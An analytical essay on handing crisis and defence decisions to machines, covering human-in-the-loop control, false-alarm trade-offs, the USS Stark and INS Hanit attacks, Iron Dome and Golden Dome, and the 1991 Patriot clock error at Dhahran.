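# Human and AI Decision-Making in Crises and Automated Defence

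## What is handed over when a machine decides in a crisis?

Automated crisis decision-making is the use of machines to recognise a danger, choose a response or carry it out when people have only minutes or seconds to act. Air-defence crews, earthquake warning agencies and the forces that watch for nuclear attack all depend on it to some degree. The practice predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. In the early 1970s the United States briefly deployed Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Army engineering psychologist Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that the computer ran the battle once a person gave approval.

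Since then, machines have become able to do more kinds of work. Software can pick out a vehicle in a video image, and language models can read a stack of reports and propose a plan. Delegating a step in a decision means giving a system the authority to take that step instead of a person. A crisis decision has several steps, and people who argue about whether "the machine decides" often have different steps in mind.

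### From detection to ceasefire

If a radar picks up a missile 60 kilometres from an air base, flying towards it at a kilometre a second, the defenders have one minute. The first step is detection, which means separating a real object from birds, weather and electronic interference. Next is classification, which establishes whether the object is a missile, an aircraft or a decoy, and whose it is. Friendly aircraft answer a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), but a missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly pilot's transmitter may have broken. Then the defenders judge intent. A ballistic missile's path is mostly enough to judge by. An aircraft descending towards the base is harder to judge, since an attacker, a lost airliner and a damaged friendly jet can all fly the same path. A person or machine then plans a response (which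 interceptor, how many, when, or perhaps only a siren), authorises it and carries it out. The last step is stopping, which means holding fire or aborting the interceptor in flight if the judgement turns out to be wrong.

Armed forces can delegate any of these steps and keep the rest. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps delegated much of the detecting and planning when it tried out the Maven Smart System, software that fuses sensor data and tracks objects. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a team of 20 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning it assesses a situation or recommends an action and leaves the choice to a person. With some loitering munitions, which are drones that double as warheads, a person flies the drone and picks the target, and the machine takes over for the final dive. Earthquake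 warning systems take every step up to and including the warning because neither scientists nor emergency managers have time to approve an alert before it goes out, as *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) points out.

*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that machines can detect and classify in seconds, while judging what an opponent means by a troop movement still takes time, context and talks with allies. The faster a warning arrives, the sooner leaders feel they must act, whether or not they understand it yet.

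Recent fighting shows the same pressure on authorisation. The US military used AI to help deliver more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours in its 2026 strikes on Iran, according to a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief AI officer reported in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. That rate, about one target every three minutes, does not measure how long anyone spent on a given strike, because many officers work in parallel, but it does show how much approval work a fast planning system can create.

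### Degrees of human control

The usual terms for human control refer to a "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it in time. With a human out of the loop, or full autonomy, the system selects and attacks targets without human input once someone has switched it on.

American policy classifies weapons by who or what selects the targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once an operator has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can still find, track and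 identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the missile, so a human "in the loop" may do no more than select the targets.

The Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, wants the department to drop the "loop" vocabulary because the label depends on where one draws the loop. With adaptive cruise control, for example, a driver who steers and sets the speed is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Drones that follow a pilot's general orders raise the same problem, and a former NATO secretary general has described a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. DiNapoli would ask instead how much control people keep over the whole system, including the choices they make in design and planning. His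 objection is a good one against the bare labels, but it has much less force against a description that names the step, such as "a person approves each launch and the computer does everything before it".

What is handed over can change with a setting or an order. Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, waits for the crew's approval before firing in its semi-automatic mode, but fires unless the crew intervenes in its automatic mode. The manufacturer Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", which usually means someone who supervises the system and can intervene, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* sensibly concludes from such cases that a weapon's autonomy depends on what its owners permit as well as what engineers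 built into it.

A person's formal role is also a poor guide to what that person can do. If a system fires eight seconds after it classifies a target, and an operator needs fifteen to check the classification, the operator has a formal veto but cannot finish the check in time to use it. People may also accept a machine's output when other evidence in front of them shows that it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Hawley, who worked on Patriot for 35 years, considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

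### Rules, trained models and agents

"Machine" covers at least three kinds of decider. The oldest follows fixed rules that engineers wrote in advance, such as a rule that classifies an object as a missile if its speed, height and heading fall within certain limits. Patriot's automatic mode works this way. The earthquake warning systems of Japan and the United States broadly do too. They estimate a quake's size and position, use an equation to predict the ground shaking, and alert every area where the predicted shaking passes a threshold. Engineers can read such rules before a crisis and trace a failure afterwards. The characteristic weakness of these systems is brittleness, a tendency to fail abruptly in situations their designers did not anticipate.

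A trained model does one task, such as recognising aircraft in images, and its behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with small drones that could identify and rank targets using onboard computer vision and adjust their course after losing the radio link. Operators still selected the final target groups. Nobody can predict what such a model will do with an unfamiliar image, so engineers have to test it and hope that the tests resemble the battlefield.

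General language models are the newest kind. They learn from enormous amounts of text, work through problems in words, and can act as agents, planning a series of actions and carrying them out with other software. The company Scale AI promotes this as "agentic warfare". Just Security finds that it does not clearly fit the Pentagon's definitions, which concern weapons, because an agent may do its work in a headquarters long before anyone aims a weapon. In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the definitions within 90 days.

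Nearly all the historical cases of crisis automation involve fixed rules, and their lessons about people apply best to the other two. Watching a screen for hours while nothing happens dulls attention, and operators who rarely do a task by hand lose the skill for it. Both effects come from the job of monitoring, which is much the same whatever the software. Hawley complains that developers dismiss such experience by saying the technology has improved, and on this point the complaint is fair.

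Patriot's error rates, such as how often it mistook an aircraft for a missile, do not predict those of an image classifier. Trained models do share some of Patriot's brittleness. They too can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and their limits are harder to find than those of a written rule. Unlike fixed algorithms, which Hawley found unable to use ambiguous material, a language model can take account of a garbled radio message or an odd flight plan. The difficulty with language models is the range of actions open to them. A Patriot battery in automatic mode can only fire or hold fire, while an agent with access to messages, databases and orders has far more possible actions, and nobody has listed them beforehand.

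### False alarms and misses

All three kinds of decider can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a warning or response when there is no real threat. A miss is a real threat that the decider fails to detect or act on. Every warning system has a threshold, the level of evidence at which it sounds the alarm, and moving the threshold trades one error for the other. An earthquake system that sends alerts for weaker expected shaking will disturb people more often over harmless tremors, but will less often fail to warn them of a damaging one. The Department of Defense accepts the same trade for weapons, since its definition of minimising failure expressly excludes getting risk as low as possible by never engaging a target.

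In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, the Norwegian defence researcher Aambø (2026) models the trade between missed attacks and false alarms using an alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate. Suppose there are four members, and each votes to retaliate in 90% of real attacks and in 10% of cases where no attack took place. If a single vote is enough, the alliance fails to answer only one in 10,000 real attacks, but it retaliates in 34% of cases where there was no attack. If all four must agree, it misses 34% of real attacks and retaliates without cause in one in 10,000 cases. Requiring three votes gives about 5% misses and 0.4% false alarms, both lower than the 10% rates of a single member. Extra information can therefore reduce both errors together, but the four must judge independently. Aambø assumes that they do, but calls it highly unlikely in reality, where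 allies share intelligence and talk to each other.

How much an alarm should be trusted also depends on the base rate, which is how common real threats are among everything the system observes. If ten of 10,000 radar contacts are hostile, a system that catches 90% of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 109 alarms. About 100 of those will be false, even though the system's error rates seem low.

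### When is a warning good enough to act on?

Whether an 8% chance of a real threat justifies action depends on what the action costs. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to work by Ångström in 1922. Suppose protective action costs C and averts a loss L if the danger is real. Acting always costs C, while waiting costs pL on average, where p is the probability that the danger is real. Acting is therefore cheaper on average whenever p exceeds C/L. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking when the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

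For a train in an earthquake zone the threshold is much lower. If a derailment is a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary stop, C/L is 1/1,000, and the train should brake whenever the chance of dangerous shaking is above 0.1%. The operator would break even with 999 needless stops for every derailment averted. PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms* estimates that a system with an excellent chance of catching the two damaging earthquakes a Californian might expect in a decade would also produce about four false warnings. About one warning in three would therefore be right, which is far better than break-even and makes automatic braking easy to defend. Whoever sets an alarm threshold is also choosing a ratio of C to L, knowingly or not, and in an automated system they choose it long before the emergency.

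A nuclear launch breaks several of the rule's assumptions. Stopping a train does the same small harm whether or not the earthquake comes, but launching on a false alarm could start a nuclear war. A more general rule uses A, the harm that acting averts if the threat is real, and H, the harm that acting causes if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when p exceeds H/(H + A). (For the train, H is C and A is L − C, which gives C/L again.) Retaliation does not stop warheads already in flight, so A may be small for a nuclear launch. If A is a tenth of H, the threshold is 91%, and if A is zero, no probability is high enough.

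Supporters of prompt retaliation reply that its value lies in deterring attacks before any warning arrives. In Aambø's model, a rational attacker holds back when the chance of retaliation is at least the attacker's gain divided by the sum of that gain and the harm it would suffer from retaliation. Deterrence is a real benefit that the C/L rule leaves out, but Aambø's formula also weakens the case for making retaliation certain. If the harm is 99 times the gain, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker as rational as the model assumes.

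Estimates of p are also hard to check. A weather service can compare its probabilities with thousands of past forecasts, but there is no series of nuclear attacks to learn from. The probability can change during a crisis too. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), a mathematical treatment that returns to Pearl Harbor, assumes that the analyst's actions do not change the odds of the crisis getting worse. That assumption is doubtful in a confrontation between nuclear powers. Putting bombers on alert may look to the other side like preparation for a strike, and its reaction then looks like confirmation of the threat. RSIS therefore suggests asking of any response whether opponents can see it, whether leaders can reverse it, whether it creates commitments and whether it closes off later options. Stopping a train does well on all four counts, whereas launching a missile does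 well on none.

### Machine, person or both

A fair comparison covers the machine alone, the person alone and the two together, each with its actual error rates and under the same time limit. Critics of automation tend to compare the machine with an ideal commander instead, and supporters with a tired one. A formula from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR gives the average cost per case. It multiplies each hit and false alarm by the cost of acting and each miss by the loss, adds them up, and divides by the number of cases. The table below uses invented numbers for the 10,000 radar contacts, ten of them hostile, with ten seconds to decide on each. A miss costs 1,000 and a correct response costs 1. The last two columns give total costs, first if a mistaken response also costs 1 (such as a siren), then if it costs 100 (such as a shot at a harmless aircraft).

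| Decider | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a mistake costs 1 | Total cost if a mistake costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 9 | 1 | 100 | 1,109 | 11,009 |
| Person alone | 6 | 4 | 20 | 4,026 | 6,006 |
| Machine, with a person who must approve | 8 | 2 | 20 | 2,028 | 4,008 |
| Never respond | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

When mistakes do little harm, the machine does best alone, because adding a person mainly adds the risk of running out of time on a real threat. When mistakes do serious harm, the person and machine do best together, and the machine alone does worse than switching everything off. The error rates are the same in both columns, so an argument for or against delegation has to consider the harm mistakes cause as well as accuracy.

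The third row also assumes that the person rejects 80 of the machine's 100 false alarms within ten seconds. To do that, the person needs information from another source, such as a radio call or a flight schedule. An operator who sees only the machine's display has little basis for overruling it, so the combination's results will move closer to those of the machine alone, with some delay added.

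## Why give a crisis decision to a machine at all?

Armed forces let machines take crisis decisions for four main reasons. An attack can arrive faster than people can respond, or it can bring more targets than a crew can handle. People become tired and frightened. An enemy may also cut the radio link between a weapon and its operator.

Human fatigue and fear are good reasons to use a machine, up to a point. A computer applies the same rule in the tenth hour of a watch as in the first, and nearby explosions do not frighten it. But people still choose when to switch it on, and they may be tired, frightened or complacent when they do. Whether lost communications justify letting a weapon act alone depends on what else it could do. An attack drone that loses its radio link close to an enemy airfield will usually be lost unless its software steers it. A patrol drone that can fly home has much less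 need of authority to act alone. Speed and volume are stronger reasons than either of these, as some simple arithmetic shows.

### The time a missile leaves

Many anti-ship missiles fly only a few metres above the sea, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar for most of their flight. The distance from a point at height h to its horizon is about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. Radar engineers use a radius a third larger than the real one, because air bends radar beams slightly downwards, as the engineering reference site RF Essentials explains. The missile comes into view when its own horizon meets the radar's, so the two distances add up:

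d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. One flying at 1,000 metres a second takes 28 seconds. Doubling the radar's height to 40 metres adds only seven to eight seconds of warning against the faster missile.

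The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding, because their interceptor needs some of it to reach the missile. Suppose the interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second and must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, and the crew needs three seconds to see whether a shot has worked. The table gives the latest times the ship can launch, counted from when the missile appears over the horizon.

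| Missile speed | Missile reaches the ship | Latest launch for one attempt | Latest first launch for two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 92 s | 70 s | 60 s |
| 1,000 m/s | 28 s | 18 s | 1.6 s |

An officer can take most of a minute to approve the first shot at the slower missile and still have time for a second, but with the faster missile, a two-second pause leaves no time for a second shot. These figures assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon. In practice, reflections from the waves can hide it for longer, which leaves the crew less time.

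The deadline is harder to meet when many missiles arrive at once. An officer who needs ten seconds to approve each launch can approve seven before the 70-second deadline, so if eight slow missiles arrive together, one gets through however good the interceptors are. The officer could approve the whole group at once, but would then no longer be judging each target. Attackers overload defences like this on purpose. Land-based systems such as Patriot have the same problem, despite Patriot's successes against missiles.

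A warship's last defence is often a rapid-fire gun that works without anyone aiming it. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes such guns as built to respond automatically, faster than a person can react. The best-known is Phalanx, which works either on its own or with Aegis, the combat system that coordinates the radars and missiles of larger American warships. Phalanx searches for targets, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has hit. The US Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact sheet lists a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire.

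In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to destroy a missile fired by Houthi forces in Yemen that had come within a nautical mile of the ship. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about six seconds. In Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), Jan van Tol, a retired captain, suggests that the missile may have flown too low for the ship to detect it until it was well inside the range of the longer-range interceptors. Nobody could sensibly ask an officer to approve each burst at that distance, but a crew can decide beforehand whether to put the gun in automatic mode.

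### Two ships with their defences on standby

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark, which was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. The attack killed 37 sailors, and the Stark never fired a shot. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and his team reconstructed the evening almost minute by minute. The U.S. Navy (2018) has released a redacted copy of their report.

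The captain, Glenn Brindel, heard about the aircraft at around 20:15 and told the officer in charge of the control room to watch it closely. At about 20:50 the sailor who operated the Phalanx went to the toilet without telling that officer. The ship's own radar picked up the aircraft at 21:01. Two minutes later a petty officer asked permission to warn the pilot by radio, and the officer in charge told him to wait, because he assumed the aircraft would fly past. At 21:05 it turned towards the ship. Nobody in the control room noticed the turn until 21:07, and by then the pilot was firing the first missile.

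In the last two minutes the crew sent two radio warnings, and a sailor left the control room to arm the decoy launchers, which took him 45 seconds. The officer assigned to the weapons console found the ship's second-in-command sitting at it and had to ask him to get up. The first missile hit at about 21:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later, with the Phalanx on standby throughout.

The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reports that Brindel told reporters he normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He also said the crew was switching it to automatic when the missile struck, which does not match the investigators' finding.

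His reason for manual mode was serious, but how sure a captain should be before firing depends on which other aircraft might be nearby. The threshold is H/(H + A), where H is the harm of a mistaken response and A is the harm that a correct one averts. Counting only lives, A is 37 if the gun would save 37 sailors. If a mistake would kill the two crew of a friendly fighter, firing is worthwhile when the probability of a real attack is above 2/39, or about 5%. If the aircraft might be an airliner with 200 people on board, the threshold rises to 200/237, or about 84%. No single setting suits a whole patrol, so the captain has to keep changing it as the traffic and the threat change.

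Sharp concluded that the Stark could have defended itself without taking the first hit if the crew had used its combat system properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Automatic mode alone might not have been enough. The Phalanx had occasionally been failing one of its routine tests, and the crew had not fired it for practice since March. The Stark also held a steady course to the end, although a turn would have given its weapons a clear line of fire.

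Israel's navy had a similar failure on 14 July 2006, during its war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. A radar-guided missile fired from the shore hit the INS Hanit off Beirut and killed four sailors. Greenberg's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* reports that about an hour earlier, an officer had switched off some of the ship's defences without telling the commander. The Jerusalem Post identifies the main one as Barak, a system that could have intercepted the missile. The officer had little reason to expect a missile attack. Military intelligence said it had told the navy in 2003 that Hezbollah had such missiles, but the information had not reached the ships. When an officer raised the possibility of an attack that morning, his seniors called the threat "imaginary and groundless".

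The navy's chief, David Ben Bashat, argued that the missile would have hit anyway, because two other ships had detected it and mistaken it for Israeli jets on their way home. In *Attack on INS Hanit!*, the naval analyst Carlson concluded from photographs of the damage that the missile came from directly behind, so the ship's own superstructure would have blocked its Phalanx even in automatic mode. Barak would have had a fleeting chance, but only in automatic mode. Carlson's account is more convincing because it rests on the angle of the attack. But Ben Bashat's point still matters when choosing a setting, because if a missile can look like a returning jet, a Barak system in automatic mode might have shot down a returning jet.

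Both ships carried machines that could react in time, but both crews kept them on standby because they did not expect an attack. When a machine handles the last few seconds, the most important human decision is which mode to put it in. Crews make that decision before any threat appears, relying on intelligence that may be wrong.

### How Iron Dome chooses its targets

Iron Dome, which has protected Israeli towns from short-range rockets since 2011, shows how much a computer can do while a person still approves each launch. Its radar detects and tracks rockets in flight. Most of these rockets are unguided, so the computer can predict where they will land from the first part of their path. Iron Dome does not intercept rockets heading for open ground. If a rocket is heading for a town or another protected site, the computer marks it red and, according to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management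 Demonstrated*, compares more than 800 possible interceptions within a few seconds. It looks for the best match of launcher, interceptor and target while avoiding no-fire zones and friendly aircraft.

The computer then recommends a plan for the operator to approve. If the operator agrees, the interceptor launches immediately. The operator can also pick another of the suggested plans or override them all. The interceptor, called Tamir, flies to the planned meeting point, finds the rocket with its own radar and explodes close to it. An Israeli military spokesman quoted in The Algemeiner's *Is Iron Dome a Failure?* says the steps from spotting the rocket's launch to planning the interception take 15 to 30 seconds.

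A human is in the loop, but nobody can review 800 alternatives in a few seconds. The operator can do little more than look for something obviously wrong, such as a friendly aircraft in the way.

Iron Dome's computer most often decides not to intercept. *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 4,500 rockets and mortar shells were fired into Israel in the summer of 2014 and that Iron Dome engaged about 800. The operator approves only launches, so the computer in effect decided by itself to let the other 3,700 or so fall. If it had miscalculated where a dangerous one would land, it would have let that one through without anyone being asked.

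Without this filtering, the system would soon run out of interceptors. A battery has three or four launchers with up to 20 interceptors each, so it can fire at most 60 to 80 times before it needs to reload. Firing at every rocket would also cost more. At CSIS's recent estimate of $40,000 to $50,000 per interceptor, firing one at every rocket in 2014 would have cost around $200 million, compared with less than $40 million for the 800 or so that posed a threat.

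Iron Dome's false alarms do little harm compared with a rocket hitting an apartment block, which makes it one of the easiest systems to justify automating. The Conversation's *As missiles fly, a look at Israel's Iron Dome interceptor* reports that it fired at mortar shells falling outside Israel in 2016 and at machine-gun bullets in 2018. Each mistake wasted some interceptors.

### What an interception rate counts

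The official interception rates for Iron Dome are high. CSIS lists claims of 85% for 2012 and about 90% for both 2014 and 2021. Israel's military told Binnie (2019), a defence journalist, that it had intercepted 86% of the rockets fired at urban areas that May. For the 2022 fighting with Palestinian Islamic Jihad, The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* reports a claim of 97%.

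Critics doubt some of these numbers, partly because videos rarely show whether an explosion destroyed the rocket's warhead or only damaged its casing. One American analyst put the effective rate at 30% to 40%, and another below 10%. The Conversation's article describes using damage on the ground as a measure instead. Israelis filed 6.7 insurance claims for property damage per rocket in 2006 and 2.4 in the 2008–2009 fighting, both before Iron Dome existed, then 2.9 in 2012 and 1.2 in 2014. Much of the fall that supporters took as proof of success therefore came before Iron Dome, and the rockets from Lebanon in 2006 had carried much bigger warheads than those from Gaza. Adjusting for warhead size gives 4.4 claims per rocket in 2006, 3.9 in 2008–2009, 4.3 in 2012 and 1.5 in 2014.

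On this evidence, Iron Dome made little difference in 2012 and a large difference in 2014. The article estimates that it stopped less than 32% of threatening rockets in the 2012 conflict and between 59% and 75% in the 2014 conflict.

The 2014 estimate is compatible with the official rate because they count different sets of rockets. The official rate covers only the rockets that Iron Dome engaged, while the estimate covers every threatening rocket in the country, including those aimed at places without a battery. If batteries covered three-quarters of the threatened places and stopped 92% of the rockets they engaged, they would stop 69% of all threatening rockets. The gap for 2012 is hard to explain by coverage alone, and the official 85% looks too high.

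The same problem affects the figures for Iran's attacks on Israel, in which the defenders relied on other systems because Iron Dome cannot stop ballistic missiles. After the first attack, in April 2024, Israel's military said that it and its allies had intercepted 99% of the drones and missiles. Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, made their own count from press reports, official statements and videos. Iran fired more than 200 slow drones, and aircraft shot down essentially all of them. It also tried to launch 110 to 130 ballistic missiles, but about half failed on their own. Of the 50 to 70 missiles left for the defences to stop, nine or ten hit the ground, which gives an interception rate of 80% to 87%.

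For Iran's second attack, in October 2024, Fetter and Wright estimated the interception rate only around Tel Aviv, where the defenders had every reason to engage each missile. They put it at 80% to 86% at most. At least 32 missiles got through at Nevatim air base, which is in a thinly populated area, possibly because the defenders were saving interceptors for the cities.

If the defenders fired two interceptors at each missile, and each had an independent chance p of hitting, the overall interception rate would be 1 − (1 − p)². An overall rate of 80% to 85% would then mean that a single interceptor hits roughly 55% to 60% of the time. Firing more interceptors at each missile raises the overall rate but uses up the supply quickly, which helps an attacker who can keep firing.

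The official figures for the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 were more modest. Israel's military put its interception rate at 80% to 90% and said that 5% to 10% of missiles were getting through, including some that it deliberately let fall on open ground, according to The EurAsian Times' *Israel’s Iron Dome Is Deliberately “Leaking Missiles”*. *How Did Israel's Missile Defense Perform in the “12-Day War”?* reports that Iran's strikes killed 28 Israelis and injured about 1,400.

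### Golden Dome and the cost of a pause

Israel's record helped persuade President Trump to order a missile shield for the whole United States in January 2025. His administration first called it the Iron Dome for America and later Golden Dome.

Fetter and Wright give strong reasons to think that the Israeli experience has little or no relevance to this plan. The United States is about 470 times the size of Israel. Iran's missiles were medium-range and carried no decoys or other countermeasures, which long-range nuclear missiles would carry. Most importantly, Iran used conventional warheads. A defence that stops 85 of 100 missiles prevents most of the damage if the warheads are conventional, but if they are nuclear, the 15 that get through would still be catastrophic.

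Golden Dome's planners hope to avoid the decoys by attacking missiles earlier. The president's order called for interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile in its boost phase, the few minutes when its engines burn. The missile is easy to see then and has not yet released its warheads and decoys.

An interceptor that must hit a missile while its engines are still burning has very little time, and waiting for human approval uses some of it. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds and satellites need 40 seconds to detect the launch and work out the missile's path. The interceptor then has 140 seconds, and if it averages 4 kilometres a second it can reach a missile up to 560 kilometres away. A ten-second pause for approval cuts its reach to 520 kilometres and the area it covers by 14%. A one-minute pause cuts the reach to 320 kilometres and the area by two-thirds. Interceptors in low orbit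 constantly circle the Earth, so only those near the launch site at the time can help, and the country would need about three times as many to make up for a one-minute pause.

A boost-phase defence would therefore need to detect, track and classify the missile and choose an interceptor automatically. It could then realistically either fire by itself or give a duty officer a few seconds to stop the launch. Political leaders could set the conditions in advance, for instance by switching on automatic mode only after other signs of an attack, but they could not usefully join the decision once the missile was climbing.

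Classification would also be harder than it is for Phalanx or Iron Dome. A missile's final path is not fixed while it is still accelerating, so the computer cannot predict the point of impact as Iron Dome does. A rocket carrying a satellite can also look much like a missile for the first minute or two. A false alarm might lead the system to destroy another country's satellite launch, perhaps over that country's territory and during a crisis, which would do far more harm than firing a Tamir interceptor at bullets.

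In May 2025 Trump promised that Golden Dome would be working before his term ends in January 2029. At the end of 2026, that leaves about two years to put in place a kind of weapon that the United States pursued in the 1980s but never deployed. Supporters say the technology has improved greatly since then. Fetter and Wright conclude that there is still no basis for expecting an effective defence against nuclear-armed missiles. No intercept over Israel has yet tested the idea of intercepting missiles in their boost phase.

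### How much of the hurry is avoidable?

The main objection to the argument from speed is that many crises allow more time than planners assume, and that defenders create some of the hurry themselves. The Stark is a good example. Brindel had known about the aircraft for almost an hour, and his crew had it on their own radar for about eight minutes. He said there had been only seconds to respond, which was true once the lookout had seen the missile. The Hanit was patrolling about 16 kilometres from a hostile shore, a distance that a missile at 300 metres a second covers in 53 seconds. A position beyond the 28-kilometre horizon would have allowed up to 92 seconds.

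Defenders can also get more warning time from better sensors. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres can see a missile 5 metres above the sea from about 235 kilometres away, by the horizon formula. That gives 13 minutes of warning against the slower missile instead of a minute and a half.

Policy can create deadlines for much larger decisions. A government that plans to launch its nuclear missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them has only minutes to decide, while one that trusts its submarines to survive can wait. Faster machines may add to the pressure, because leaders who learn of a threat sooner feel they must act sooner, as RSIS notes about early warnings. One side's faster system also gives its opponent a reason to speed up.

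Supporters of automatic defence reply that extra time helps only when people use it, and that an attacker can wait until they are not paying attention. The Stark's crew had eight minutes and spent most of them assuming that the aircraft would fly past. Radar aircraft cannot watch over every ship, and ships sometimes have to sail close to a hostile coast. Even with plenty of warning, a person or a machine has to fire in the last half-minute, and a fast missile leaves no time to ask for approval. The supporters are right about that step. The crew can best use the earlier minutes to decide whether the automatic mode should be on.

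A missile's flight time does not limit decisions about retaliation. After Iran's attack in April 2024, Israel's government waited six days before striking back, and after the October attack it waited 25. Fetter and Wright quote an analyst who thinks Israel would probably have hit Iran harder if the missiles had done serious damage. If that is right, the speed of Israel's interceptors gave its leaders more time to decide how to respond.

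## Why did the Patriot missile system shoot down friendly aircraft?

Both misses and false alarms by Patriot have led to deaths. In February 1991, a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In the spring of 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing all three people on board. Somebody in the Army had seen signs of the fault before each of these incidents.

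### A clock that ran slow

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery protecting the air base at Dhahran failed to intercept a Scud, a short-range ballistic missile, which hit an Army barracks there. The strike wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart, and by then its radar was looking for the Scud in the wrong place.

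Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. To turn the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1, which a computer cannot store exactly. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimals, and Patriot's computer had room for only 24 bits. The stored number was too small by about one part in 2²⁰, or roughly one in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error had grown to

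360,000 ÷ 2²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds

A third of a second matters a great deal when the target is a Scud. Once the radar had picked up something that looked like one, the computer predicted where it would appear next and ignored everything outside a small window around that point. The clock error pushed the window away from the missile, and a shift of half the window's width was enough to lose it. GAO calculated how the error grew:

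| Hours since last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. Either way, the battery could not have intercepted the missile, because the window was only about 275 metres wide.

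A slow clock alone should have had little effect on the tracking. A prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the computer reads both times from the same slow clock, the errors almost cancel. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Skeel traced the problem to an earlier software change. Programmers adapting the old software to fast ballistic missiles had written a more accurate way of converting the time, but they used it in only some of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a slow time from an accurate one, which left the whole error of a third of a second in the result.

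The Army had two weeks' notice of the problem, because on 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the window shifted by 20% of its width after eight hours. American commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders to their own batteries because they feared the recorders would shut the batteries down. A linear extrapolation of the Israeli figure would have shown that the system lost its target after about 20 hours. Nobody did this calculation, because officials assumed that no crew would leave a battery on for that long. Patriot's designers had expected it to move around Europe and run for a few hours in each place.

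The office finished a software correction on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned crews about "very long run times" without specifying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

Requiring a person to approve every launch does not protect against this kind of failure, because the battery had no track to fire at and so there was no launch to approve.

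### An automatic mode from a nuclear defence

Patriot kept its good reputation after its failure at Dhahran. The Army's project manager claimed that it had succeeded against 70% of Iraqi Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported that two of the main documents behind this figure did not support it. Hawley, the Army psychologist, thinks celebrating Patriot's performance made the Army complacent and led it to rely on a part of the system it had once told crews not to use.

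In semi-automatic mode, Patriot resembled earlier air-defence missiles. But one of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the control logic for its automatic mode came from Safeguard, the nuclear missile defence of the early 1970s. Handing the battle to a computer was reasonable for Safeguard because its crews would have used it only in a nuclear war, when wasting an interceptor would matter very little compared with letting a warhead through.

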